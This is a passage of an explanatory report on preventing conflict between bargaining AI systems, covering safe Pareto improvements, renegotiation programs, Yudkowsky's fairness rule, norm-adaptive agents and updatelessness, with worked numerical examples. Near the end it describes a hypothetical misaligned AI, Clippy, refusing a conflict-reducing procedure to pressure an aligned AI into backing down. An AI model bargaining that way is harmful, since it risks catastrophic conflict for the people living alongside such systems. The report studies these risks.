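|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 40 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 40 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 40 |

Clashes become milder but more frequent, and the average payoff stays at 40. If both sides had kept demanding 60 only a third of the time, a safeguard worth 20 would have raised each side's average to about 42.2. Once the safeguard is worth 40, demanding 60 carries no risk.

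In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk separates two versions of the worry. In one, the counterpart joins the SPI and then bargains harder. Suppose B knows that A will demand 60, and B would normally settle for 40. If both join an SPI that gives each side 40 when their demands clash, B can demand 60 and still be sure of at least 40, but A's payoff then falls from 60 to 40.

In the other version, the counterpart stays out of the SPI and bargains harder against agents that have joined, perhaps because it sees their willingness to join as weakness. The SPI works only between participants, so it doesn't make any resulting conflict less harmful.

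A can deal with the first risk by joining only if B won't demand more as a result. That condition has no effect on a counterpart that never joins, so the second risk depends on what A believes about such counterparts.

### How a renegotiation program works

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the main answer to these worries. Unlike the players Oesterheld and Conitzer had considered, its players can say how likely each outcome is. Each player submits the program with the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about which program the other will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, so conflict is still possible.

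In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and each gets 0. Each principal may think the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on the slot its principal prefers. If both think this and submit insistent programs, the meeting doesn't happen.

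A renegotiation program starts from its owner's original strategy, which the paper calls the *default*, and proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the other side's program. If that program can't renegotiate, it simply plays its default against it.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up that outcome in its renegotiation rule, which assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both players.
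4. If both programs' rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that replacement. Otherwise, it plays its part in the original outcome.

Suppose both principals turn their insistent programs into renegotiation programs whose rules replace any mismatch with slot 3. The defaults still clash, but the principals now meet at slot 3 and get 1 each.

In step 2, the two defaults play against each other without the renegotiation stages, so B's default can't raise its demand in response to A's willingness to renegotiate. But B may have chosen a tougher default because it expected to meet programs like A's.

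### Why each player would choose to renegotiate

To see whether A should renegotiate, DiGiovanni and colleagues compare an ordinary program with a renegotiation program that uses it as its default. There are three cases:

- **B's program can't renegotiate.** A's program plays its default, so A gets the same payoff as before, as long as B's program doesn't treat A differently for being willing to renegotiate.
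- **B's program can renegotiate, but the two rules give different replacements.** Both programs play their defaults, and again A gets the same payoff, provided that A's ordinary program would not have reacted to B's renegotiation stage.
- **The rules give the same replacement.** A does at least as well as before.

So A never loses by renegotiating, and gains whenever the replacement is better for A. This holds only if A is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. When a renegotiation program finds no match, it behaves exactly like its default, so the other side has no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

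Less confidence might not be enough. Suppose A demands 60, and joining an SPI has a 30% chance of turning a fight into a payoff of 40 for A, an average gain of 12. But some counterparts might accept 40 if A hasn't joined and demand 60 if it has. A would lose 60 by joining whenever it met one of them, so it should stay out if it thinks the chance of meeting one is above 20%. Such a counterpart would hurt itself too, because A's program still demands 60 and the resulting fight leaves the counterpart with nothing instead of 40. A counterpart that understood A's program would therefore have no reason to behave this way.

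The argument also assumes that the players submit their programs independently. B's choice then can't depend on A's, so A can take B's program as given, however tough it is. This shows that A should join if SPIs are available, but not that B would have been equally tough if SPIs had never existed.

### The full-concession guarantee

A renegotiation program of this kind helps only if both sides' rules give the same outcome to replace the clash, and the players may disagree about which outcome to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by having each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the clash goes ahead.

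With these programs, and under assumptions much like the earlier ones, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the 60/40 game, the efficient outcomes range from (60, 40) to (40, 60), including lotteries between them, so each player is guaranteed 40, which is what it would get by conceding completely to the other's demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of guaranteed payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*, following Matthew Rabin's 1994 work on talks before a game. Rabin had shown that such talks guarantee these payoffs if the players know each other's strategies, but not if their beliefs may be wrong.

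Suppose A and B both demand 60 and their sets don't overlap, so both would get 0. A can add all the outcomes that give B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B can add all the outcomes that give A exactly 40 and B at least 40. The only outcome they both add is (40, 40), so each side gets 40 without having agreed on a fair split.

A's offer doesn't reward B for causing a clash, because it gives B only what B could have had by conceding. If A offered B 45 after a clash, B would prefer clashing to conceding, and might refuse outcomes it would otherwise accept. The Center compares A's offer to Yudkowsky's rule, which also avoids giving the other side more than it deserves for holding out.

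A's program has to tailor its offer to its counterpart. Suppose B's program would have settled for (54, 36), a lottery that gives A the 60–40 split nine times in ten and otherwise leads to a fight. If A's program offered (40, 40) to every counterpart, the selection rule might choose that over (54, 36), since neither outcome is better for both players, and A would get 14 units less. So against this B, A's program adds only outcomes that give B 40 and A at least 54.

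The proof compares A's program before and after the addition, for every program that A thinks B might submit. If B's set contains none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it contains some and the players would otherwise have clashed, they get one of the added outcomes, which is no worse for either of them. If they would have agreed anyway, the new options are at least as good for both as that agreement, and the proof requires the selection rule to then choose something at least as good for both. So neither A nor B ever loses by making the addition. When both make it, their sets must overlap at or above the guaranteed payoffs. The result extends to any number of players.

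This proof needs its own no-punishment assumption. A must be certain that B's program won't respond to the addition by removing outcomes from its set. At most, B's program may add some of the outcomes that A added.

The players must also be willing to add outcomes when this doesn't change their expected payoff. A could add only its favourite outcome, (60, 40), and B could add only (40, 60). Neither addition can hurt the player who makes it, but if both stop there, their sets still don't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a player who loses nothing by accepting more outcomes will accept them.

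The guarantee's value depends on how bad it would be to concede completely. Suppose A and B can divide 100 units in any way, and each would lose 40 in a war. Full concession is worth 0, so each side is guaranteed to avoid the loss but not to get any of the 100 units. The guarantee adds nothing in the Demand Game between Aliceland and Bobbesia, because one efficient outcome is for one country to invade while the other is unarmed. That outcome is worth −5 to the victim, which is worse than the −3 it would get from war. DiGiovanni and colleagues' method may still improve on war in this game, but it isn't guaranteed to.

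### Why renegotiation can't promise more

Players may settle for (40, 40) even when (50, 50) is possible, because each may expect the other to concede nearly everything. Suppose A is confident that B's set will include outcomes worth 59 or 60 to A. A has no reason to accept outcomes that give B more than 40, since the selection rule might pick one of them over A's favourite. If B is equally confident about A, the two sets meet at (40, 40).

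More rounds of renegotiation may not help, even if each round must make both players better off. A can offer B only slightly more each time because it still expects B to concede nearly everything by the last round. If B does the same, they might finish at (41, 41). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems of this kind, for any fixed number of rounds, there are beliefs that leave the players arbitrarily close to the guaranteed minimum. These beliefs satisfy the no-punishment assumptions, so those assumptions aren't enough to guarantee more. Players with more modest expectations may still do much better.

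### Doubts about the assumptions

The Center wants to relax or better understand several assumptions behind these results, including that the agents commit independently of each other. If A publicly joins the SPI first, B can choose its demand knowing that A will soften any clash, which creates moral hazard. The proof compares A's options against a fixed program for B, but here A's choice may change B's program. DiGiovanni and colleagues had also noted that moving first might reveal private information, for instance that A is afraid of a fight.

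The Center reports that, in unpublished work, the core of the argument did not seem to depend on the commitments being made at the same time, but it still needs to check this. More speculatively, it suggests that advanced AI systems could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment, as well as to the commitment itself.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a broader framework in which agents can commit in stages and their abilities change over time. For example, an agent might first commit never to accept less than 50 and choose the rest of its program later. It might also shut off information about the other side's commitments, to show that a tough demand can't influence it. The framework doesn't require agents to maximise expected utility or be able to verify each other's source code. It describes the choices agents face, but does not yet establish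 when they would choose an SPI.

The no-punishment assumptions are also open to doubt because agents may know little about each other. The assumptions are plausible if B studies A's program closely and sees that a tougher demand would lead to a fight. But B may avoid studying it for fear that A could exploit what B learns, and might then check only whether A uses SPIs.

Suppose fewer than a third of SPI users demand 60, while more than a third of other agents do. If B doesn't use SPIs itself and knows only which group A belongs to, it does best to demand 60 from SPI users and 40 from everyone else. An A that demands 60 would then get 60 from B if it doesn't use SPIs, and nothing if it does. B demands more from an SPI user because of a reasonable guess about the group, not out of spite, but this A demands more than most of that group.

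The published algorithm has a more specific problem, which the Center credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out. The algorithm offers the full-concession payoff to any counterpart with a program of the right type, however that counterpart renegotiates. Suppose B's program would normally accept (50, 50) after a clash, but B considers insisting on (42, 58), which A's program might refuse. If B would get nothing after a refusal, insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 86%. If A's offer guarantees B 40 after a refusal, the chance only has to be above 56%. A can therefore lose a better agreement by making the offer.

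A natural remedy is for A to offer the fallback only if B renegotiates no harder than it would have without the offer. A tougher B would then lose the protection that made toughness attractive. The Center's argument for the no-punishment assumptions already relies on a conditional offer like this, but the published algorithm doesn't include one. This omission doesn't affect the mathematical result, but it makes the result's assumption about B harder to defend. The Center thinks adding the condition is probably straightforward, but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works.

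A conditional offer makes it more important for A to verify what B would have demanded without the offer. In a program game, A can find out by reading B's code. Without access to the code, A can't tell whether B would have demanded 60 anyway. But Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that openness can also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

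Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid much of this difficulty. They leave enough real danger to keep each player as cautious as before, so neither has to check what the other would have chosen by default. But token games can't help in the 60/40 game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes some progress on these questions since April but says that very limited capacity is holding the research back.

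### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

An agent considering an SPI will want some assurance that its counterpart hasn't raised its demands because of it. The Center proposes two ways to define this, both of which it treats as provisional:

- **Participation independence:** the agent's demands are the same as they would have been if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
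- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent's demands are the same as they would have been if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

The first definition varies what the counterpart does, while the second varies what the agent believes about the counterpart when it sets its demands. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. It therefore satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

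Some illustrative numbers show how this could happen. Suppose A is choosing between demanding 60 and demanding 50 of 100 units, and thinks B will demand 40 with probability 70% and 50 with probability 30%. If B takes part in the SPI, a clash leaves each side with 40. Otherwise, a clash leaves both with nothing. A's expected payoffs are:

| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 54 | 42 |
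| **A demands 50** | 50 | 50 |

If A thinks B is 80% likely to take part, demanding 60 is worth 51.6 on average, so A demands 60 whether or not B takes part. If A had known that B would stay out, it would have demanded 50. A estimates a 6% chance that B stays out and demands 50. This leads to a real fight, which A would have avoided by demanding 50.

A could instead demand 60 from participants and 50 from everyone else. This would be better for A if B's behaviour were fixed, but it would lead B to stay out. If B wanted 50, it would get 40 by taking part and 50 by staying out. Participation independence removes this reason to stay out, because B faces the same demand either way.

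In the setting studied by DiGiovanni and colleagues, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because the players choose their defaults independently and renegotiation leaves the demands in those defaults unchanged. Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough for each player to prefer an SPI. But foreknowledge independence is not automatic, because the players may still choose tougher defaults when they expect others to renegotiate.

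The case for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, although the Center says some SPI researchers consider it important. The requirement's main attraction is that if developers give an AI system the ability to use SPIs and other systems refuse to take part, the system will at least be no more likely to fight them than it was before.

A has a reason to violate foreknowledge independence, since demanding 60 is worth 1.6 units more to it than demanding 50. One remedy is for A to adopt a surrogate goal before setting any demands. A would then value every clash at 0, so demanding 60 would be worth 42 to it and demanding 50 would be worth 50, and it would demand 50.

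This remedy also has to cover decisions made long before any negotiation. The Center quotes Oesterheld's concern about someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years. If they expect that system to use surrogate goals, they may train their other systems differently in the meantime. By the time the new system takes over, they may already have made the choices that determine how hard it bargains.

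## What the agents must already agree on

A safeguard can also fail because the two sides don't share it. Each of the three proposals helps agents cope with a disagreement about who should get what, but only if they already agree on something else, such as a list of norms or a choice of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). If they disagree about that too, they have to settle that dispute before the proposal can help.

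### The undefined fair point

Yudkowsky's rule specifies how an agent should respond when a bargain departs from the fair outcome, N, but it doesn't define N. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives one reason N is hard to define. Utilities have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change what the agent would choose. So there is no standard way to split utility evenly.

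In Yudkowsky's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the fairness of (12, 12) can't depend on the numbers being equal, because multiplying B's payoffs by ten would make them unequal without changing how B behaves. The same outcome would become (12, 120), and the bargain that A ought to refuse would change from (9, 14) to (9, 140). In this game, A and B can instead appeal to symmetry because they have the same options, but many disputes are not symmetric.

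One reader of the post observed that people get by because they are similar enough to imagine themselves in each other's place. They can also use money as a stand-in for utility, although a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Two AI systems built for different purposes may not be similar enough to imagine themselves in each other's place.

Another reader proposed the Nash bargaining solution, with gains measured from the Nash equilibrium, and claimed that no other reasonable formula is independent of the units. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is too, and the two systems in *The Commitment Races problem* go to war because one uses the Nash solution and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky. The proposal also needs a single Nash equilibrium to measure gains from, and the 60/40 game has three. If A measures from the equilibrium in which it gets 60, the formula awards A 60, and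 B can get 60 in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied that he was asking how to use N once an agent has it, and that a good answer might help to identify N. *Cooperative Oracles* likewise takes as given which outcomes each player considers fair. Neither approach requires the players to agree on what is fair, but the more they disagree, the more they waste.

### Which safe Pareto improvement?

SPIs avoid the question of fairness, but a game may have several of them. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding an action, DL′, to the Demand Game. It works like sending only the leader (DL), except that if both countries choose it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The parliaments could then replace a war with either a harmless clash of leaders or a peaceful annexation. Both countries prefer either outcome to war, but Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the clash.

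Suppose the annexation is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, and another new action would let Bobbesia annex the desert on the same terms. Each parliament can insist on the SPI that favours its own country or comply with whatever the other wants. If both comply, they use the harmless clash. If both insist, their instructions don't match and the war goes ahead. When their commissions are heading for a clash, the parliaments face these payoffs:

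| | Bobbesia insists | Bobbesia complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland insists** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland complies** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the same as in the original dispute over the desert, but the countries are safer than before, provided the commissions' pay still makes them fear a clash as much as a war. If the commissions and the parliaments all play the mixed equilibrium, the commissions clash one time in sixteen and both parliaments insist one time in sixteen, so war breaks out only one time in 256.

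A player may not know which SPI it prefers. One SPI might mostly improve on war, while another mostly improves on the other outcomes. To choose between them, the player has to judge how likely each outcome is, and SPIs were designed for players who can't judge that.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this selection problem but argue that players can benefit from SPIs without solving it. A player can accept whatever SPI the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In the Demand Game, every such SPI removes the war, so even a fully compliant country gains. The instructions must also say what happens if everyone is compliant, but Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may be the natural choice.

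Compliance puts an agent at a disadvantage if the other side can anticipate it. In the 60/40 game, B could demand an SPI under which every clash ends with 60 for B and 40 for A. If A complied, it would get 40 instead of nothing from a clash, but B could then demand 60 without risk.

The players could also use a formula to choose an SPI, such as the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across players and outcomes. A computer can find this SPI efficiently if the representatives choose among tokens. But comparing one player's improvement with another's requires a common scale. For a clash in the 60/40 game, the formula gives an even split. If we double the numbers that represent B's payoffs, it gives 60 units to A and 40 to B, although neither side's preferences have changed.

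The players don't have to agree on a single SPI if they use the renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues. But they still need a common rule for choosing among the replacements that appear on both programs' lists, and A may want a rule that always favours A.

This disagreement may matter less than it seems. If B's program can read A's list, it can work out which outcome B's preferred rule would have selected and offer only that one, making it the only one available under A's rule. So neither side has much reason to argue over the rule, as long as each expects the other to bargain equally hard whichever rule they use.

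### Norms for choosing norms

The norm-adaptive agents of Stastny and colleagues need at least one norm in common and a way to settle on it. Being willing to switch norms isn't enough, even if the agents accept exactly the same ones. Suppose A and B both accept norms X and Y, and each switches whenever it sees the other following a different norm. If A starts with X and B starts with Y, they keep switching at the same time and never follow the same norm. If either agent instead chooses between X and Y at random after each mismatch, they will eventually match.

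Agents with no norm in common may share a *higher-order norm*, a norm for choosing between norms. For example, two agents may both be willing to toss a coin to choose between their preferred norms. In the 60/40 game, this gives each side 50 on average.

A coin toss is less likely to settle the asymmetric concert game, where player 1 favours Bach, worth (4, 1), and player 2 favours Stravinsky, worth (2, 2). The coin toss is worth (3, 1.5) on average. If player 2 favours Stravinsky because it is the more equal outcome, it can object to the coin toss for the same reason. An agent that judges procedures by their expected results will apply its original norm to the choice of procedure as well. A higher-order norm resolves the dispute only if both agents value the procedure for its own sake, or if their norms happen to support the same procedure.

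### Passing a clash to the next level

In Clifton's hierarchy of conditional commitments, the agents' commitments include this upward movement. If they clash at one level, they go to a bargaining process at the next. They continue until a process settles the matter peacefully, or until one of them runs out of levels or refuses to go on, in which case they fight.

Extra levels don't necessarily make a fight less likely. Suppose a clash in the 60/40 game leads to a second round with the same two demands, and a clash in that round leads to a fight. In the mixed equilibrium, the second round is worth 40 to each side. A first-round clash is then no worse than conceding, so both sides may as well demand 60 in the first round. That round settles nothing, and the chance of a fight is still one in nine. Adding a third or fourth round makes no difference, because both sides keep demanding 60 until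 the last one.

Delay can discourage this. If half the resource is lost before the second round, that round is worth only 20 to each side. In the mixed equilibrium, each side then demands 60 in the first round half the time, and the chance of a fight falls to one in 36. But the sides lose resources whenever they reach the second round, and each still averages 40.

The hierarchy works much better if its last level is a procedure that both sides accept. If that level is a fair coin toss between 60–40 and 40–60, both sides may still demand 60 at first, but they then toss the coin and average 50 each. A side could refuse to build this level and stick to its demand for 60. It would then be following the firm policy from the 60/40 game, which is the better choice if the chance that the other side is also firm is below one in five.

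Moving up a level can also help if the agents have less to disagree about there. Suppose that each level narrows the range of splits still in dispute, but a fight would still cost both sides everything. If the two sides can demand either the larger or the smaller share, the danger falls quickly:

| Shares in dispute | Demanding more pays if the chance that the other side does so is below | Chance of a clash in the mixed equilibrium |
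|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 33% | 11% |
| 55 or 45 | 18% | 3.3% |
| 51 or 49 | 3.9% | 0.15% |

Diffractor expected disagreements about ROSE points to shrink in this way when agents bargained over them repeatedly, but disagreements about SPIs or norms need not shrink. In the extended Demand Game, for example, the parliaments had as much at stake in choosing an SPI as their commissions had in claiming the desert.

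### One dispute under all three proposals

The proposals are easier to compare if the same two agents use each in turn. The example and arithmetic are this report's own. Agents A and B have 100 units to divide. They can agree on any split from 60–40 to 40–60, and can also draw lots or leave units unclaimed. If they fight, both get nothing. Each sincerely believes that a fair split gives it 60.

| What the agents do | A gets | B gets |
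|---|---|---|
| Stick to their demands with no safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| Give each side what the other thinks fair (Armstrong's scheme) | 40 | 40 |
| Use Yudkowsky's rule, with a penalty of 1 unit for every 10 conceded | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Keep demanding 60, but renegotiate with full-concession offers | at least 40 | at least 40 |
| Use norm-adaptive policies with no norm in common | 0 | 0 |
| Use norm-adaptive policies that share only the norm of an even split | 50 | 50 |
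| Use norm-adaptive policies, with only B willing to accept the other's norm | 60 | 40 |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, A would let B have 40 if A got 60. For each unit less than 60 that A gets, it lets B have a tenth of a unit less. B does the same, so both end up with *u*, where *u* = 40 − 0.1(60 − *u*). This gives *u* = 34/0.9, or about 37.8.

The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, but both have to use the rule, and each has to know what the other gains from a bargain. Both also lose a lot if the penalties are too steep. In the original list of concessions, the other side lost one point for every two that the agent gave up. At that rate, A and B would get only 20 each, and they would get nothing if the other side lost two points for every three.

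Suppose B thinks an even split is fair, and A privately agrees but claims that it deserves 60. With the gentler penalty, A gets about 48.9 and B gets about 38.9. If A had been honest, both would have got 50. The rule takes away A's reason to exaggerate, but if A does it anyway, B loses 11.1 units while A loses only 1.1.

Renegotiation doesn't require any idea of fairness. It protects both sides from a fight if their programs can read each other and use compatible procedures, and if the assumptions behind full-concession offers hold. The bargain can still be unequal. If A demands 60 and B gives way, B gets 40, and renegotiation never starts because there is no clash.

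If A and B could divide the 100 units in any way, the guarantee would be zero, but Yudkowsky's rule would still give them 37.8 each, because it starts from what they consider fair. The rule therefore gives more than the guarantee when very unequal bargains are possible but neither side thinks they are fair.

Norm-adaptive policies have the most varied results. They can avoid waste entirely, but only if the agents share a norm and can find it before they fight. They offer no protection against a stubborn counterpart, which gets its full 60.

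### Combining the proposals

Agents can add renegotiation to either of the other two approaches. DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition of an SPI allows the players to start from any programs, including ones that use norm-adaptive policies or Yudkowsky's rule.

Renegotiation fits well with norm-adaptive policies. If A and B find a shared norm, they follow it. If they don't, renegotiation gives each of them at least 40 instead of nothing. But it also weakens their reason to be flexible. Without renegotiation, A gains 40 by accepting B's norm when B is stubborn. With renegotiation, A gets at least 40 even if they clash. A still has a reason to accept an even split, which would give it 50 if B accepts one too.

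Renegotiation is harder to combine with Yudkowsky's rule, because it can undo the rule's penalty. Both agents would prefer 40 each to the 37.8 they get under the rule, so full-concession offers would take them to Armstrong's outcome. That brings back the weakness of Armstrong's scheme. If B claims 60, A gets 40 whether it concedes or also claims 60, so A can hurt B without losing anything.

Renegotiating all the way to 50–50 would be worse still, because A would then gain 10 by claiming 60 instead of conceding. Renegotiation is safe for any fixed pair of claims, but it can change which claims are worth making. An agent that relies on the penalty must therefore refuse to renegotiate some wasteful outcomes, even though renegotiating would make both sides better off.

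Yudkowsky's rule can also protect a norm-adaptive agent from stubborn counterparts. Suppose B usually accepts A's norm when A won't accept any other, but fights 17% of the time. A then averages 49.8 instead of 60, slightly less than the 50 it could expect if both were flexible. B averages 33.2. If A sincerely has no other norm, they lose a combined 17 units on average and gain nothing from the deterrent. B also has to decide that 50 is the most A should get, so it needs its own answer to the question Yudkowsky left open.

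## Whether more capable AI systems would avoid the problem unaided

Under the proposals so far, developers would prepare AI systems for disputes that may be years away. This work might be unnecessary if AI systems become much better than people at reasoning about each other, since they may then find their own ways to bargain without fighting, or at least rediscover the known ones.

### The case for optimism

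Capable systems would have tools that human negotiators lack. They could let each other inspect their code, or build a joint successor to carry out whatever they agreed. They could also follow a policy like Yudkowsky's, which accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side doesn't benefit from making it.

Such a policy is less reckless than it sounds when a fight would be a disaster, because a smaller chance of a more destructive fight is enough to deter the other side. Suppose that a fight in the 60/40 game leaves each side with a loss of *L* units and that A considers 50 fair. If B insists on 60 and A fights with probability *f*, B expects 60(1 − *f*) − *Lf*. To keep this below 50, A has to fight with a probability greater than 10/(60 + *L*). This threshold is one in six if a fight leaves both sides with nothing, one in 20 if each side loses 140 units, and one in a thousand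 if each loses 9,940.

The average amount A loses under the policy grows little as fights become more destructive. When A fights instead of settling for 40, it ends up 40 + *L* units worse off, so against a firm opponent it loses about 10(40 + *L*)/(60 + *L*) on average. That is 6.7 units when *L* is zero, and it stays below 10 however large *L* is. An opponent that understands the policy won't be firm in the first place. B also gains nothing by committing early, since A responds to a firm demand the same way whenever B made it. But if B is firm anyway, there is still a small chance of catastrophe, and anyone living alongside the two systems would share that risk.

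In the discussion of the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the researcher Martín Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would surely be intelligent enough to reach efficient agreements and stay out of commitment races. Soto disputes this view in the post. Yudkowsky's own claim in the comments is narrower. He writes that a rational agent should never have to avoid information, unless another agent is punishing it for learning and loses something by doing so, but he doesn't say that superintelligent agents will always reach agreement. He also notes that he had no time for a longer answer, so his wider view appears there only in Soto's paraphrase.

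### What updatelessness can and can't do

Yudkowsky's comment concerns updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what situation they are in. A standard puzzle, counterfactual mugging, shows how they differ from other agents. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

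Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains the agent nothing. An ordinary agent would therefore like to commit to paying before the coin is tossed, but if it can't, it will refuse afterwards. An updateless agent pays without needing to commit in advance.

The same reasoning applies when an agent discovers that its opponent has locked in a demand for 60. Considering only the situation it now faces, the agent does better by giving way. An updateless agent instead asks which policy would have been best before it knew about the demand. A policy of sometimes refusing might have discouraged opponents from making such demands. The agent can safely look at what its opponent has done, because looking doesn't force it to yield. Yudkowsky describes learning, for such an agent, as reacting to new information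 as its past self would have wanted.

This weakens the argument that agents must hurry to commit before they learn too much. Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn freely, but says the difficulty is deciding how much its actions should depend on what it learns. If its actions depend on the opponent's demand, the agent can avoid fighting an opponent that cannot back down, but other opponents may exploit that flexibility. The agent has to judge from its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with, which opponents it is likely to meet and therefore which risk matters more.

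Two updateless agents can therefore still fight. Suppose A and B both have priors under which nearly everyone gives way to a demand for 60 that can't be softened. The best policy under either prior is to demand 60 whatever the other agent turns out to be doing. The agents will then fight even if they can read all of each other's code, because each decided beforehand that nothing it read would change its demand.

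DiGiovanni reaches the same conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which compares two such agents to drivers in a game of Chicken who must choose at the same time.

DiGiovanni allows that a variant called *open-minded* updatelessness could prevent some conflicts. Such an agent does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. If it had made a clashing commitment only because it had never considered another impartial way to divide the gains, it could correct the mistake. But a wiser past self might still have wanted to ignore the opponent's demand, so greater wisdom doesn't remove the motive for clashing commitments. The agent would also have to convince others that it was updateless, which DiGiovanni considers a big assumption.

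A commenter on Soto's post proposed as a compromise that agents update on everything they work out by thinking but remain updateless about what they observe. Thinking clearly would then never put an agent at a disadvantage. Soto replied that he would gladly follow this rule if he could be sure that others would not exploit agents that did. He wasn't confident of that, because different systems might start from very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converged. But he also thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, because of the values and habits of thought that particular systems happen to have. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether a general principle guarantees safety.

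### Why skill may not carry over

People who expect superintelligent systems to solve this problem often argue that such systems would do many things that now seem impossible, so they could presumably avoid a pointless war. Soto thinks this is a good rule of thumb for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a particular human at Go. But beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve. He thinks reaching efficient agreements is similar, because smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also to get slightly more for themselves. Optimists have to assume that the ability to cooperate grows faster than the ability to get more for oneself.

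The comparison with Go is imperfect because one player's win at Go is the other's loss, while two bargainers both want to avoid a war. Extra intelligence on both sides can at least help them do that. But their interests remain opposed on how to divide the gains, and incompatible commitments arise from that opposition.

DiGiovanni similarly distinguishes *collective action problems*, in which the agents want the same outcome but can't reach it, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. Conditional commitments can solve collective action problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni says that collective action problems come from nature, whereas bargaining problems come from other agents, who can adapt to any solution. An AI system could therefore excel at science, engineering and even teamwork without having learned how to settle a dispute with an equally capable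 rival.

A common reply is that each system should follow a rule like Yudkowsky's, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni argues that, even if everyone who uses the rule agrees on what split is fair, it solves the whole problem only if nearly all powerful agents use it, or if those who don't will choose their policies in response to it.

He doubts that agents will reliably respond this way. Agents that use the Fair Policy deliberately avoid basing it on the other side's choice, because they don't want to invite exploitation. The other side may avoid basing its own policy on theirs for the same reason.

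He also doubts that nearly all powerful agents will end up using the Fair Policy. Capable agents tend to converge on the same methods when one method works best for everyone, as in mathematics, but how well a bargaining policy works depends on who else is bargaining. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's rule, for example, the firm policy does better than the graduated one if more than one counterpart in six always gives way. A system whose past counterparts gave way one time in ten will therefore learn the graduated policy, while one whose counterparts gave way one time in four will learn the firm policy. Each has learned the best policy for the agents it met, but when the two meet, they fight one time in five.

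Agents that accept the same decision theory may still disagree in practice. They might describe the dispute differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. An agent can't infer that its rival will make a fair demand just because both accept the same theory.

A system may also have a reason to reject a procedure that would prevent a fight. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a misaligned AI called Clippy declines to use Yudkowsky's lists of concessions with an aligned AI called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the lists, and expects Friendly to demand more once they have removed the danger of a very costly conflict. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but that promise would be hard to verify. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is too confident about Friendly backing down,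 but says that showing this would take a separate argument.

Despite these objections, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are generally less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and evolution tends to favour agents that care about symmetrical ideas of fairness. But he thinks the usual arguments for expecting peace are too weak to justify the confidence people place in them. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly thinks AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely.

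### Commitments made too early to fix

The AI systems that make the important decisions might not be superintelligent. A system can become powerful enough to enter a high-stakes dispute long before it is as good at bargaining as it could be. Its developers may also have made some decisions for it without knowing that these would later determine how hard it bargained.

Stefan Torges describes how this could happen in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Training might unintentionally give a system fixed ideas about which bargains are fair or which threats are credible. These ideas could depend on the random numbers used to initialise a network or on the opponents it happens to face in training. One system might then consider a threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff. This difference can persist because the evidence each system sees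 may fit several explanations of the other's behaviour.

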